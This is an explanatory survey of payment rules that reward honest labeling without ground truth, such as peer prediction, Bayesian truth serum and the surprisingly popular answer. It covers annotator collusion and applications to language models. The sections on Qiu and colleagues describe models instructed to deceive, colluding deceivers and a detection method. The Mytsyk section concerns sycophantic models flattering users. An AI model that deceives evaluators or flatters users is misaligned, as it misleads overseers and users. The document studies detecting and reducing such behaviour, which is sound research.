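Differences in taste also complicate the forecasts. Fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies will rate the same film differently, so the developer has to model each group separately and work out what a report from one group implies about a peer from another. If the developer does this well, a member of an honest minority doesn't have to agree with anyone to be paid, because a report from an annotator whose taste is the exact reverse of Ben's predicts his report as well as one from an annotator who shares his taste.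 If the developer doesn't know that the minority exists, the forecasts won't match its members' beliefs, and they may earn more by misreporting.

Annotators may also know things about their peers that the developer doesn't. Miller and colleagues would let annotators report such beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item. Bayesian truth serum goes further by asking every annotator to predict how others will answer. But even if everyone's beliefs match, another equilibrium in the example pays more than honesty. If all annotators always report "acceptable", each scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest annotators.

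### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve both problems by using more than one task. Ana and Ben share one task, and each also has a task that the other doesn't. Ana's payment for the shared task is

(1 if their labels on the shared task agree, otherwise 0) − (1 if Ana's label on her other task equals Ben's label on his, otherwise 0).

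The second part measures how often the two annotators would agree if their labels had nothing to do with each other. If everyone always reports "acceptable", both parts equal 1 and nobody earns anything.

The table shows Ana's average payment when Ben is honest, 80% of responses are good, and an annotator who reads a response judges it correctly 90% of the time.

| What Ana does | Agreement on the shared task | Agreement on unrelated tasks | Average payment |
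|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
| Always reports "acceptable" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads and reports the opposite | 18% | 38.5% | −0.205 |

If the developer paid for plain agreement, reading the responses would raise Ana's chance of being paid only from 74% to 82%. Under this scheme, she earns nothing unless she reads them. The developer doesn't need to know that 80% of responses are good, because the annotators' labels on other tasks reflect this.

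Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful work and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that annotators earn no more in any other equilibrium. They earn as much in only one other, where they all read carefully and then report the opposite of what they think. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this equilibrium unnatural, risky and unlikely in practice.

The proof assumes that there are two possible labels and that every annotator who makes an effort is right more than half the time. It also assumes that tasks look alike until an annotator has worked on them, so nobody can decide in advance to be careful on some and careless on others. Each label must also count towards the second part of the formula as often as it counts towards the first, because a label that counted only towards agreement would bring back the incentive to guess the popular answer.

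### More labels and stronger guarantees

Many annotation tasks have more than two labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Counting only exact matches would then be too strict, because a 4 from Ana and a 5 from Ben both suggest a good response. In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues introduced the correlated agreement mechanism, which treats two labels as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance predicts. As before, it subtracts the agreement found across unrelated tasks. However, it may pay the same for a 4 as for a 5, so annotators may have no reason to distinguish between them.

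Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed a more general principle in 2019. The developer pays Ana the mutual information between her labels and Ben's, which is how much her labels reveal about his. If Ana adds noise to her judgments, merges two labels or always gives the same one, she can't raise this amount above what her honest judgments would give, whatever Ben does with his own. But the developer needs a very large number of shared tasks to measure mutual information accurately.

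Kong found a way around this in 2020 with a measure that needs only a few tasks. The developer splits the shared tasks into two halves and makes a table for each, counting how often Ana and Ben gave each combination of labels. With two labels, the determinant of such a table is

(both chose 1) × (both chose 2) − (Ana 1, Ben 2) × (Ana 2, Ben 1).

Ana's payment is the product of the two determinants. If she always gives the same label, both determinants are zero. If she clicks at random on a fifth of the tasks, each determinant shrinks on average to 0.8 of its value under honest labeling, so her average payment falls to 0.64 of what it would have been.

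| Payment rule | Tasks needed | Guarantee for honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | One shared task and one other task each | An equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats |
| Correlated agreement | The same if the developer knows which labels go together, many more if not | An equilibrium that nothing else beats, and that pays more than any uninformative one |
| Mutual information | Unlimited for an exact guarantee | At least as good as any other strategy, whatever the peer does |
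| Determinants | Twice the number of possible labels, all shared | At least as good as any other strategy, whatever the peer does |

The determinant rule comes close to being strategyproof with as few as four shared tasks, but its guarantee depends on annotators treating every task the same way. If Ana and Ben can tell tasks apart in advance and coordinate their answers, they can produce correlated answers without judging any of the tasks.

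### Why comparisons need a different rule

All four rules assume that the tasks are alike before anyone reads them, and that the answer to one task doesn't help predict the answer to another. Comparisons among several responses to the same prompt break the second assumption. If Ana prefers response A to response B, then A is probably good, and Ben will probably prefer A to response C. Agreement between Ana's answer to the first comparison and Ben's answer to the second is then not due to chance, so subtracting it no longer has the intended effect. Comparisons from unrelated prompts, shown in random order, come closer to meeting these assumptions.

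Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn the connection between comparisons into a payment rule. Call Ana's two responses a and a′, and let a″ be a third response to the same prompt. Ben compares a″ with a′, and Cleo compares a″ with a. Each reports s = 1 for the first response in their pair or s = −1 for the second, and Ana earns

s_Ana × s_Ben − s_Ana × s_Cleo.

Ana gets a bonus for matching Ben and a penalty for matching Cleo. If she prefers a to a′, she has some evidence that a is strong and a′ is weak. She should then expect a″ to do better against a′ than against a, so Ben is more likely than Cleo to report 1.

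For example, suppose Ana prefers a, and people with her preference can expect 65% of others to favor a″ over a′ but only 35% to favor a″ over a. Ben's report then averages 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, and Cleo's averages −0.3. On average, Ana earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 if she honestly reports 1 and −0.6 if she lies. If all three always give the same report, the bonus and the penalty cancel and everyone earns 0.

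The rule rewards Ana for being consistent with Ben and Cleo. When both of them prefer a″, or both prefer the response they compared it with, Ana earns nothing whatever she reports. When Ben prefers a″ to a′ and Cleo prefers a to a″, their reports imply that a is better than a′. Ana then earns 2 if she agrees and loses 2 if she disagrees, since the three preferences would then form a cycle. Adding 2 to every payment would ensure that nobody owes money.

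Ana only has to compare one pair, and the developer doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs. But for every pair in the dataset, other annotators must compare each of the two responses with the same third response. Chen and colleagues show that adding the missing comparisons makes a dataset at most six times as large. If each prompt has only two responses, the developer first has to generate more.

### When the rule works for comparisons

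Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium in which all annotators behave alike pays more. Here too, annotators who all reverse every answer earn the same as if they were all honest. The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity: if most people prefer a to a′ and most prefer a′ to a″, then the majority for a over a″ must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model has this property because the largest gap among three scores is between the highest and the lowest.

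Real preferences may not meet this condition. Suppose that the best of three responses beats the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. This could happen if the best and the worst differ in ways hard to weigh against each other. The majority preferences are still consistent, but if every order of the three responses is equally likely beforehand, honest annotators would lose 0.21 per comparison on average and liars would gain as much.

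To test the rule on real preferences, Chen and colleagues calculated what it would have paid people in an existing dataset who had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They first selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had similar regional backgrounds and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. With their real answers, the women would have earned an average of 0.137 per comparison, and 76% of them would have earned more than zero. When the researchers replaced all answers with random ones, only about half the women would have earned more than zero. When they randomized only one woman's answers, her pay fell in most cases.

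The selection was meant to limit violations of transitivity, but it hardly affected the results. Across all 5,000 people in the dataset, the average payment was 0.138, and 78.5% earned more than zero. Roughly a quarter of all sets of three kinds of sushi violated strong transitivity, so the rule seems to work even when the assumption doesn't fully hold. But the reward for honesty was small. An average of 0.137 means that Ben was only about 7 percentage points more likely than Cleo to match Ana, compared with 30 points in the worked example. The developer would have to scale up the payments considerably to make up for the effort of reading two long responses.

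A second test used friendships in place of transitivity. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so the rule can pay a person for agreeing with a friend and charge them for agreeing with a stranger. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. They treated whether a user listened to a given artist as that user's honest answer. About 32% of users listened to Lady Gaga, and honest answers about her would have earned 0.37 on average, while random answers would have earned almost nothing. Honest answers about the Beatles would have earned only 0.137 on average, and the rule worked less well for less popular artists.

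The Last.fm test involved no comparisons, but it suggests how a developer could pay members of an honest minority fairly. If Ana's bonus depends on a peer who shares her outlook, she doesn't lose money by disagreeing with most of the pool. But the developer would have to know who shares her outlook, and a clique would benefit from being identified as a group of friends, since its members' bonuses would then depend on one another.

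Without such matching, the rule can penalize honest dissent. Chen and colleagues give the example of phones, where some people want the newest technology and others want something cheap and reliable. An annotator from one group may gain by misreporting if both peers come from the other. In the worked example, if 30% of annotators have exactly opposite preferences to the other 70%, and the developer picks peers at random, an honest member of the minority loses 0.24 per comparison on average and would gain 0.24 by lying. Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that annotators have similar preferences about the quality of language model outputs. But disagreement was common in MultiPref, so this assumption may often fail for RLHF data.

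### Letting a language model make the forecasts

Miller and colleagues' rule requires a forecast of Ben's report for each report that Ana might make. A developer can calculate these forecasts by hand when there are two possible labels, but not when the reports are free text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to make the forecasts. They apply peer prediction to answers written by other language models, aiming to train and rank models too capable for their supervisors to check.

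Their method has three roles. The source is the participant whose answer the method is scoring, the target is another participant who answered the same question, and the expert is a language model that predicts the target's answer. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, first without the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

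A source scores 0.69 if its answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1. Participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average score as a source. Popularity alone earns an answer nothing, because the second term subtracts what the expert already expects. The idea is that understanding a problem makes a participant better at helping the expert predict both right answers and typical mistakes.

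Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This is the assumption that Miller and colleagues needed too. A second theorem relaxes it: participants and experts may have different beliefs, as long as these come from the same population and don't differ too wildly. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. The required number is

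(16c/ε) × ln(c/ε + |A|/δ),

where c measures how much beliefs can vary, ε is the largest gain from lying that the developer will accept, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

This number can be very large. With c = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, it is about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it rises to about 1.6 million. The formula gives a sufficient number, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the small groups in the experiments.

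### Training and ranking models with peer scores

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from mathematics, science, law and other subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. For each question, the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest peer scores, and they trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO.

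The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. The more usual approach is to ask a language model to judge each answer directly. Training on peer scores from the tiny expert worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Peer scores were also better at telling honest from deceptive models when the expert was much weaker than the participants. A judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the source. A misleading source then makes the expert's prediction much worse and gets a very low score.

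But the method got worse with larger experts. The table shows the correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
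| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to receive higher peer scores than right ones. The researchers' explanation accounts for a loss of sensitivity in this case, but not for wrong answers scoring higher. They advise testing several experts on questions with known answers and using the best one, so a developer still needs some trusted answers to set up the method.

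Results also differed greatly between subjects. The correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because participants' prior beliefs differ less in science and mathematics.

The number of deceivers also mattered. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher against two deceivers, and results were mixed against three. The deceivers were copies of one model with the same instructions, so their lies were probably similar and each helped the expert predict the others. The theorems cover only participants who lie on their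 own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to future research.

### From language models to human annotators

The expert is the most useful part of this method for human annotation. As the expert, a language model could estimate how likely Ben is to prefer a response, before and after learning what Ana preferred. These estimates would replace the prior that Miller and colleagues needed to know. The method would work best if annotators also explained their choices, because a choice between two responses alone gives the expert very little information. However, the expert would have to predict the preferences of many different kinds of annotators. If it didn't account for some annotators' consistent preference for short answers, its forecasts for them would be wrong, and they could again gain by misreporting.

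The evidence from training models carries over less well to human annotators, who have to believe that honest reporting will earn them more. Training pushes a model toward higher scores whether or not it understands the scoring. Miller and colleagues worry that people who report honestly and get a low payment by chance will blame their honesty, and that few will want to check the mathematics. They suggest inviting outside experts or auditors to vouch for the system.

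Peer scores worked best on questions with right or wrong answers, but many preference comparisons are about tone, length or politics. Chen and colleagues tested their rule on matters of taste, using sushi rankings and music choices, but the people who made them didn't know about any payment. The results show that honest answers would have earned more than random ones, but not how people would behave if their pay depended on the rule.

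## Asking annotators to predict the others: Bayesian truth serum

To pay Ana for what her label reveals about Ben's, Miller and colleagues' developer has to know how annotators expect one another to answer. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed simply asking them. Under Bayesian truth serum (BTS), every annotator answers two questions about a pair:

1. Which response is better?
2. What percentage of annotators will choose each response?

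The payment also has two parts. The information score depends on the annotator's choice. Anyone who chose answer k earns

ln(actual share of k / geometric mean of the predicted shares of k),

where the geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. The score is positive if more annotators chose k than the group had predicted. The prediction score rewards an accurate answer to the second question. With two possible answers, A and B, it is

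(share of A) × ln(predicted A / share of A) + (share of B) × ln(predicted B / share of B),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose that 30 of 100 annotators choose B and 70 choose A, and that all of them predicted 20% for B and 80% for A. B is surprisingly common, meaning more common than predicted, so those who chose it get an information score of ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.41, while those who chose A get ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Everybody also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. If everybody had instead predicted 40% for B, the same 30 votes would make B surprisingly rare. Choosing B would then score ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29, and choosing A would score ln(0.70/0.60) = +0.15.

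If both parts have equal weight, the payments to the whole group sum to zero, so a developer would add a fixed amount to everyone's pay.

The prediction score also discourages annotators from manipulating the information score. An annotator who chose B could make B look more surprising by predicting 5% for it instead of 20%. In a group of 100, this lowers the geometric mean of the predictions only slightly, raising the annotator's information score by 0.014 but reducing their prediction score by 0.30. A single annotator therefore loses by doing this, though a large enough clique can gain.

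### Why honesty is an equilibrium

BTS relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In Miller and colleagues' example, an annotator who finds a response acceptable expects 71.2% of the others to agree, and one who finds it unacceptable expects 53.6% to accept it. The group's average prediction falls between these figures, so an annotator who accepts the response expects more acceptances than the group predicts, and one who rejects it expects more rejections. Both therefore expect their own honest answer to be surprisingly common.

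With those numbers and a large group of honest annotators, when Ana finds a response unacceptable, her information score averages +0.15 if she says so and −0.19 if she lies. She does better by being honest even though she expects to be in the minority. The developer no longer needs to know how many responses are good or how often annotators accept them, because the annotators' predictions supply this information.

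But the annotators must still share a common prior, meaning the same beliefs about the others before they form their own opinion. Suppose Ana prefers B and thinks that 25% of annotators will choose it, but expects the others to overestimate its popularity and predict 35%. She would then expect to score ln(0.25/0.35) = −0.34 for honestly choosing B and +0.14 for choosing A. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that people in published datasets often have very different priors.

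The incentive also vanishes if annotators know too much about each other's answers. If a data vendor published the running vote on each pair, everyone would predict it correctly, no answer would be surprising, and all information scores would be close to zero.

The other requirement is a large group, and the necessary size depends on the annotators' prior, which the developer doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows how BTS can fail with three annotators. In its example, there is a 70% chance that 80% of annotators would find a response acceptable, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. If Ana finds it acceptable, she believes there is a 76.4% chance that another annotator will agree. Yet if the other two are honest, her average score is −0.45 if she reports honestly and +0.30 if she lies.

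This happens because Prelec's formula for finite groups compares Ana with each colleague in turn and leaves both her report and that colleague's out of the averages. With three annotators, only one report remains, and the formula smooths each answer's share to one third or two thirds to avoid zeros. Even if the remaining annotator accepts the response, "acceptable" gets a share of only 67%, below the predicted 76%, so it looks surprisingly rare.

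### Three annotators, or no predictions

Witkowski and Parkes designed Robust BTS, which works with three or more annotators as long as there are only two possible labels. It asks the same two questions but uses the answers differently:

1. Take Ben's prediction of how many annotators will accept the response.
2. Move it up if Ana accepted the response and down if she rejected it. The size of the step is Ben's prediction or 1 minus his prediction, whichever is smaller.
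3. Score the result as a forecast of Cleo's report. A forecast y earns 2y − y² if Cleo accepts and 1 − y² if she rejects.
4. Score Ana's own prediction against Cleo's report in the same way, and pay her the sum.

Suppose Ana accepts the response, while Ben rejects it and predicts 33.9%. The developer raises Ben's prediction to 67.8%. If Cleo accepts, Ana earns 0.90 from this adjusted prediction and 0.94 from her own prediction of 76.4%.

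Ana earns more on average by answering honestly. The scoring rule penalizes her, on average, by the square of the distance between the adjusted forecast and what she would believe if she knew Ben's opinion as well as her own. If she finds the response acceptable, that belief is always higher than Ben's prediction. The steps up and down from his prediction are equally long, so the upward step, which an honest answer produces, always ends closer to that belief. In the example, the adjusted forecast earns her 0.79 on average if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. Payments are never negative, whereas in the original BTS a prediction of 0% or 100% can lead to an unlimited loss.

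Robust BTS still needs a common prior, and it rewards agreement more than surprise. If all three annotators always accept and predict that 100% of the others will accept, each earns 2, the highest possible payment.

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, drop the prediction question. The developer instead publishes R, the distribution of past reports, and pays an annotator who matches a randomly chosen peer in inverse proportion to how common the label has been:

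payment = 1/R(label) − 1 for a match, and −1 otherwise.

If 80% of past reports were "acceptable", a match on that label pays 0.25 and a match on "unacceptable" pays 4. Suppose Ana finds a response unacceptable and now thinks there is a 35% chance that Ben will too. She earns 0.35 × 5 − 1 = 0.75 on average if she reports this honestly and 0.65 × 1.25 − 1 = −0.19 if she lies. An annotator who doesn't read the response, and so knows only the past distribution, earns zero on average with either label.

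This works only if R is close to what annotators believe before they read. After reading, each may revise their beliefs differently, as long as the label they consider right gains the most in relative probability. Faltings and colleagues think this is much more realistic than BTS's assumption that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction.

In preference comparisons, if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, left and right have each won about half of the time. The rule then pays the same for every match, which rewards annotators for guessing the popular answer. The developer could keep separate records for longer and shorter responses, but would have to guess which features matter. Under BTS, annotators predict the others' answers for the particular pair they are judging, so their predictions already account for its length, tone and anything else they notice.

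### The surprisingly popular answer

BTS determines what annotators earn, but not which label the developer should use for training. The same two questions can also help the developer choose a label. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another one.

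In one study, most people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who knew this expected many others to get it wrong. Both groups predicted a high share of yes votes. The actual share was lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", was the surprisingly popular one.

An example with two possible worlds shows why this should happen. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people answer yes, and if it isn't, 60% do. People know both percentages but not which world they are in, and before they think about the question they consider the two equally likely. Those who lean towards yes then predict 78% yes votes, and those who lean towards no predict 66%. In the world where Philadelphia isn't the capital, the predictions average 73% and the actual share is 60%, so "no" is surprisingly popular. In the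 other world, the predictions average 77% and the actual share is 90%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. The majority answers yes in both worlds, so a majority vote can't distinguish them.

Asking people how confident they are would not solve this. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions that have opposite correct answers, even though ideal reasoners would cast the same votes with the same confidence on both. In the Philadelphia data, people on both sides were about equally confident.

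Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On state capitals it made 48% fewer. It also helped when art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. The average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above that threshold, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec summarized the idea as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention".

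The rule can't do better than the majority if people have no idea what others think. On the Philadelphia question, if 60% answer yes and everybody predicts an even split, "yes" is surprisingly popular and the rule gives the wrong answer. The economist Aurélien Baillon raised this concern to MIT News. The same problem may explain why the rule made only 14% fewer errors on general knowledge questions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of those questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. Lehmann also cites later studies by other researchers in which the rule did little or no better than simpler methods.

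The rule can also overrule a correct majority. Suppose 70% of annotators correctly choose response A, but they find the answer so obvious that they predict 80% will choose it. The rule then selects B. On questions of taste, there may be no error for the rule to correct. If 70% prefer the gold necklace and the group predicted 80%, people have misjudged each other, but the model still shouldn't be trained to recommend silver. The rule therefore suits annotators who give evidence about a fact. If annotators represent a population or have authority to decide, a developer could still use their predictions to calculate their pay, but should count their votes as they are.

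### Combining the answers of language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) adapts these ideas to combining the answers of several language models. All the models answer many questions, and the results are used to calculate how likely one model is to give an answer when another has given it. These probabilities replace the predictions, which the models are not asked to make.

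Ai and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. They first shuffle the answer options so that no option is more common than another across the dataset. Majority voting then compares an answer's votes with an equal share for every option. The surprisingly popular rule compares them with the votes predicted from the other models' answers, which is a higher threshold for the correct answer if most of those answers are correct. They explain that the rule works with people because it corrects a systematic bias in what crowds believe, and that this bias is much weaker in language models.

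The missing predictions may matter too. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that this question misleads others. A probability averaged over thousands of questions doesn't show which ones are misleading.

The researchers therefore propose a variant called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which uses the same probabilities and provably has an advantage over majority voting. Their other method, Optimal Weight, gives a model of accuracy x the weight ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)), where K is the number of options. For two options, this is the weight from the Dawid-Skene model. Optimal Weight requires the models' accuracies, so two practical versions estimate them from agreement between the models. Those versions did best overall in tests on UltraFeedback (a preference dataset), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and data from a maternal health program. So for language models,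 this information was most useful for estimating reliability, as latent-annotator models do.

### Surprise as a reward in training

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the BTS score to train a language model not to change its answers to suit the user. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion, and then checked the questions. For every training question, the model produces 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The researchers treat the 64 responses as a group of annotators and score them with BTS. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely, without using the correct answers.

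Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true, and 40 of the 64 responses agree. If the predicted agreement was 75%, "true" scores ln(0.625/0.75) = −0.18 and "false" scores ln(0.375/0.25) = +0.41, so training pushes the model away from the user's opinion. But if the predicted agreement was only 50%, "true" scores +0.22, and training pushes the model toward that opinion. The predictions therefore have to become accurate before training can reduce flattery. Mytsyk and colleagues expected flattery to increase temporarily at the start of training, and it did in four of five runs with BTS scores.

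They tested the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B on 100 held-out questions, asking each with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the prompt included the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares this result with those of other rewards, in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
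|---|---|---|
| BTS | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correctness, using known answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Robust BTS with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model eventually gave nearly the same answer to every question. The prediction score alone worked surprisingly well, although it doesn't depend on whether a response answers "true" or "false". Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. They suggest that the instructions themselves may have had an effect, since they promised a reward for answers more common than expected. Responses with the majority's answer may also have tended to make better predictions.

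The comparison of the four payment rules is harder to interpret. In theory, Robust BTS has the stronger guarantee, because it holds for any group of three or more, but it didn't reduce flips. BTS and Peer Truth Serum, which both pay more for rarer answers, did. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this premium made the difference. When responses drift towards the user's opinion, paying for a match with a peer doesn't counter the drift, while a premium for rarity favors the responses that haven't shifted. But Robust BTS also scores each response against only two others instead of all 64, so its rewards are much noisier, and this alone might explain why it failed. The prediction score worked without any premium, which is further evidence against the conjecture. The researchers ran each version only once.

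The effect varied between models. On the same questions, flips hardly changed for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.2-3B showed no significant improvement. Phi-3-mini improved but later in training collapsed onto a single answer, and the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose an earlier version. In conversations where the user pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their position for longer on average, three of them significantly so. A developer who has correct answers can get similar results from ordinary training on questions with added user opinions, which reduced SmolLM3's flips to 1% with about one eightieth of the compute.

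These experiments show that surprise can be used to train a model without correct answers, at least when the model already knows the answer and is only giving in to the user. After training, SmolLM3 was two points less accurate on prompts that left out the user's opinion, so the training restored answers the model would have given without it and taught the model no new ones. The researchers note that a model with mistaken beliefs would keep them.

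The results are not evidence about how people respond to BTS. The 64 responses come from one model with one prompt, so they have a common prior by construction, unlike a group of annotators. Annotators might also misunderstand the payment, distrust it or decide that an accurate prediction isn't worth the effort, and sampling from a model doesn't test for these problems.

### What people do under BTS

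Most human studies of BTS don't test the formula either. Prelec suggested that researchers could simply tell participants, without explaining the formula, that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 payment rules of this kind, calls this the "intimidation method" because it works whether or not the researchers calculate a score.

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) often works well. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People who really had to give the money donated 44%. When the question was hypothetical, people said 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty paid. BTS removed less of the exaggeration in Barrage and Lee (2010), where 40% supported a donation in a real vote, 81% in a hypothetical vote, and 66% in a hypothetical vote with BTS instructions.

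There is little evidence about the effect of the score itself. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names they recognized from a list that included made-up ones. They received no assurance about honesty but saw their BTS score after each answer, and they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the experiment went on. But when Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, live scores added little to the effect of the instructions. For Peer Truth Serum, Lehmann found two studies, one on students grading each other and one on online workers, that both reported a small improvement in data quality. He concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using any of these rules in practice yet.

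The assurance is true only if the other annotators are honest and the method's assumptions hold, so a developer who gives it without checking may be misleading annotators. People who take part in one short survey may never notice, but annotators who label for months and compare their pay might, and they would then have reason to distrust other instructions too.

### Collecting predictions with preference labels

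To use BTS, a developer would have to collect annotators' predictions and often more labels per pair. Many preference datasets have one label per pair, which is too few for any of these rules. Robust BTS needs three annotators per pair, so a developer with a fixed budget could label at most a third as many pairs, and fewer still because predictions take annotators time. The original BTS would need far more annotators per pair. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, which is enough for robust BTS, but it has no predictions.

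Sampling could reduce the cost. The developer could give a random 10% of pairs to three annotators and the rest to one, and ask for a prediction only after an annotator has submitted a label. This would take 20% more labels instead of 200% more. Annotators couldn't tell in advance which labels would count towards their pay, so they would have a reason to be honest on all of them. But only a quarter of the labels would be on the selected pairs, so payments for those labels would have to be four times as large to provide the same incentive, and annotators' earnings would be more uneven.

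The prediction question also has to name the right group. Mytsyk and colleagues asked their model about "people" but scored its predictions against its own responses. For annotators, the question should be about the others on the project, whose labels determine the score. If the project later hires in another country, annotators need to know this to predict well. If the payment uses logarithms, the developer should also limit predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%.

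Before paying annotators this way, the developer could run a pilot to test the common-prior assumption. If it holds, and annotators differ only in which response they prefer, those who chose the same response in a pair should make roughly the same prediction. If some of them predict 30% and others 80%, the assumption fails for that pair, and honest reporting may not be their best choice. Lehmann notes that BTS makes this easy to check, but that no study has reported doing so.

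## When payment rules resist collusion

Annotators can sometimes earn more by colluding even when a payment rule makes honesty an equilibrium. This collusion takes four forms, and different theorems apply to each.

| Threat | Example | What the theory offers |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators give one constant answer | Everybody marks every response "acceptable" | Several rules pay less for this than for honesty |
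| All annotators swap the labels | Everybody picks the response they think is worse | Without outside knowledge, no rule can always pay less for this than for honesty |
| A limited group coordinates | Thirty of 100 annotators accept everything, and the rest are honest | Under some rules, honesty remains the best choice up to a known group size |
| All annotators rely on a shared cheap cue | Everybody picks the longer response | Protection only if the developer can observe the cue |

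### Everyone gives the same answer

When a payment rule has several equilibria, designers have to predict which one annotators will settle on, a problem economists call equilibrium selection. Annotators have a reason to prefer the equilibrium that pays them the most, so designers try to make the honest equilibrium pay the most.

Payment rules can't resist collusion when there are only two labels and each annotator is compared with a single peer. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains why. For honesty to pay, an annotator must earn more by matching the peer's label than by differing from it, whether the peer accepts or rejects the response. Always accepting and always rejecting are then equilibria too. Honest annotators sometimes disagree and lose money when they do, so at least one of these constant answers pays more than honesty.

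Their example is about customers rating a plumber, but it applies equally to annotators who mark single responses. Suppose that 80% of responses are good, and that an honest annotator accepts a good response 90% of the time and a poor one 15% of the time. The rule pays Ana $1.54 if she and her peer both accept, $2.62 if both reject, and nothing if they disagree. Honest annotators earn about $1.40 per response on average, whereas annotators who all agree to always reject earn $2.62 per response.

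People do find such equilibria. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, with participants playing together in real time over many rounds. According to Lehmann, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform and showed them what each combination of reports would earn, without explaining the mathematics. Participants quickly began to coordinate on dishonest reports that paid more, and they reported less honestly than people who received a flat fee.

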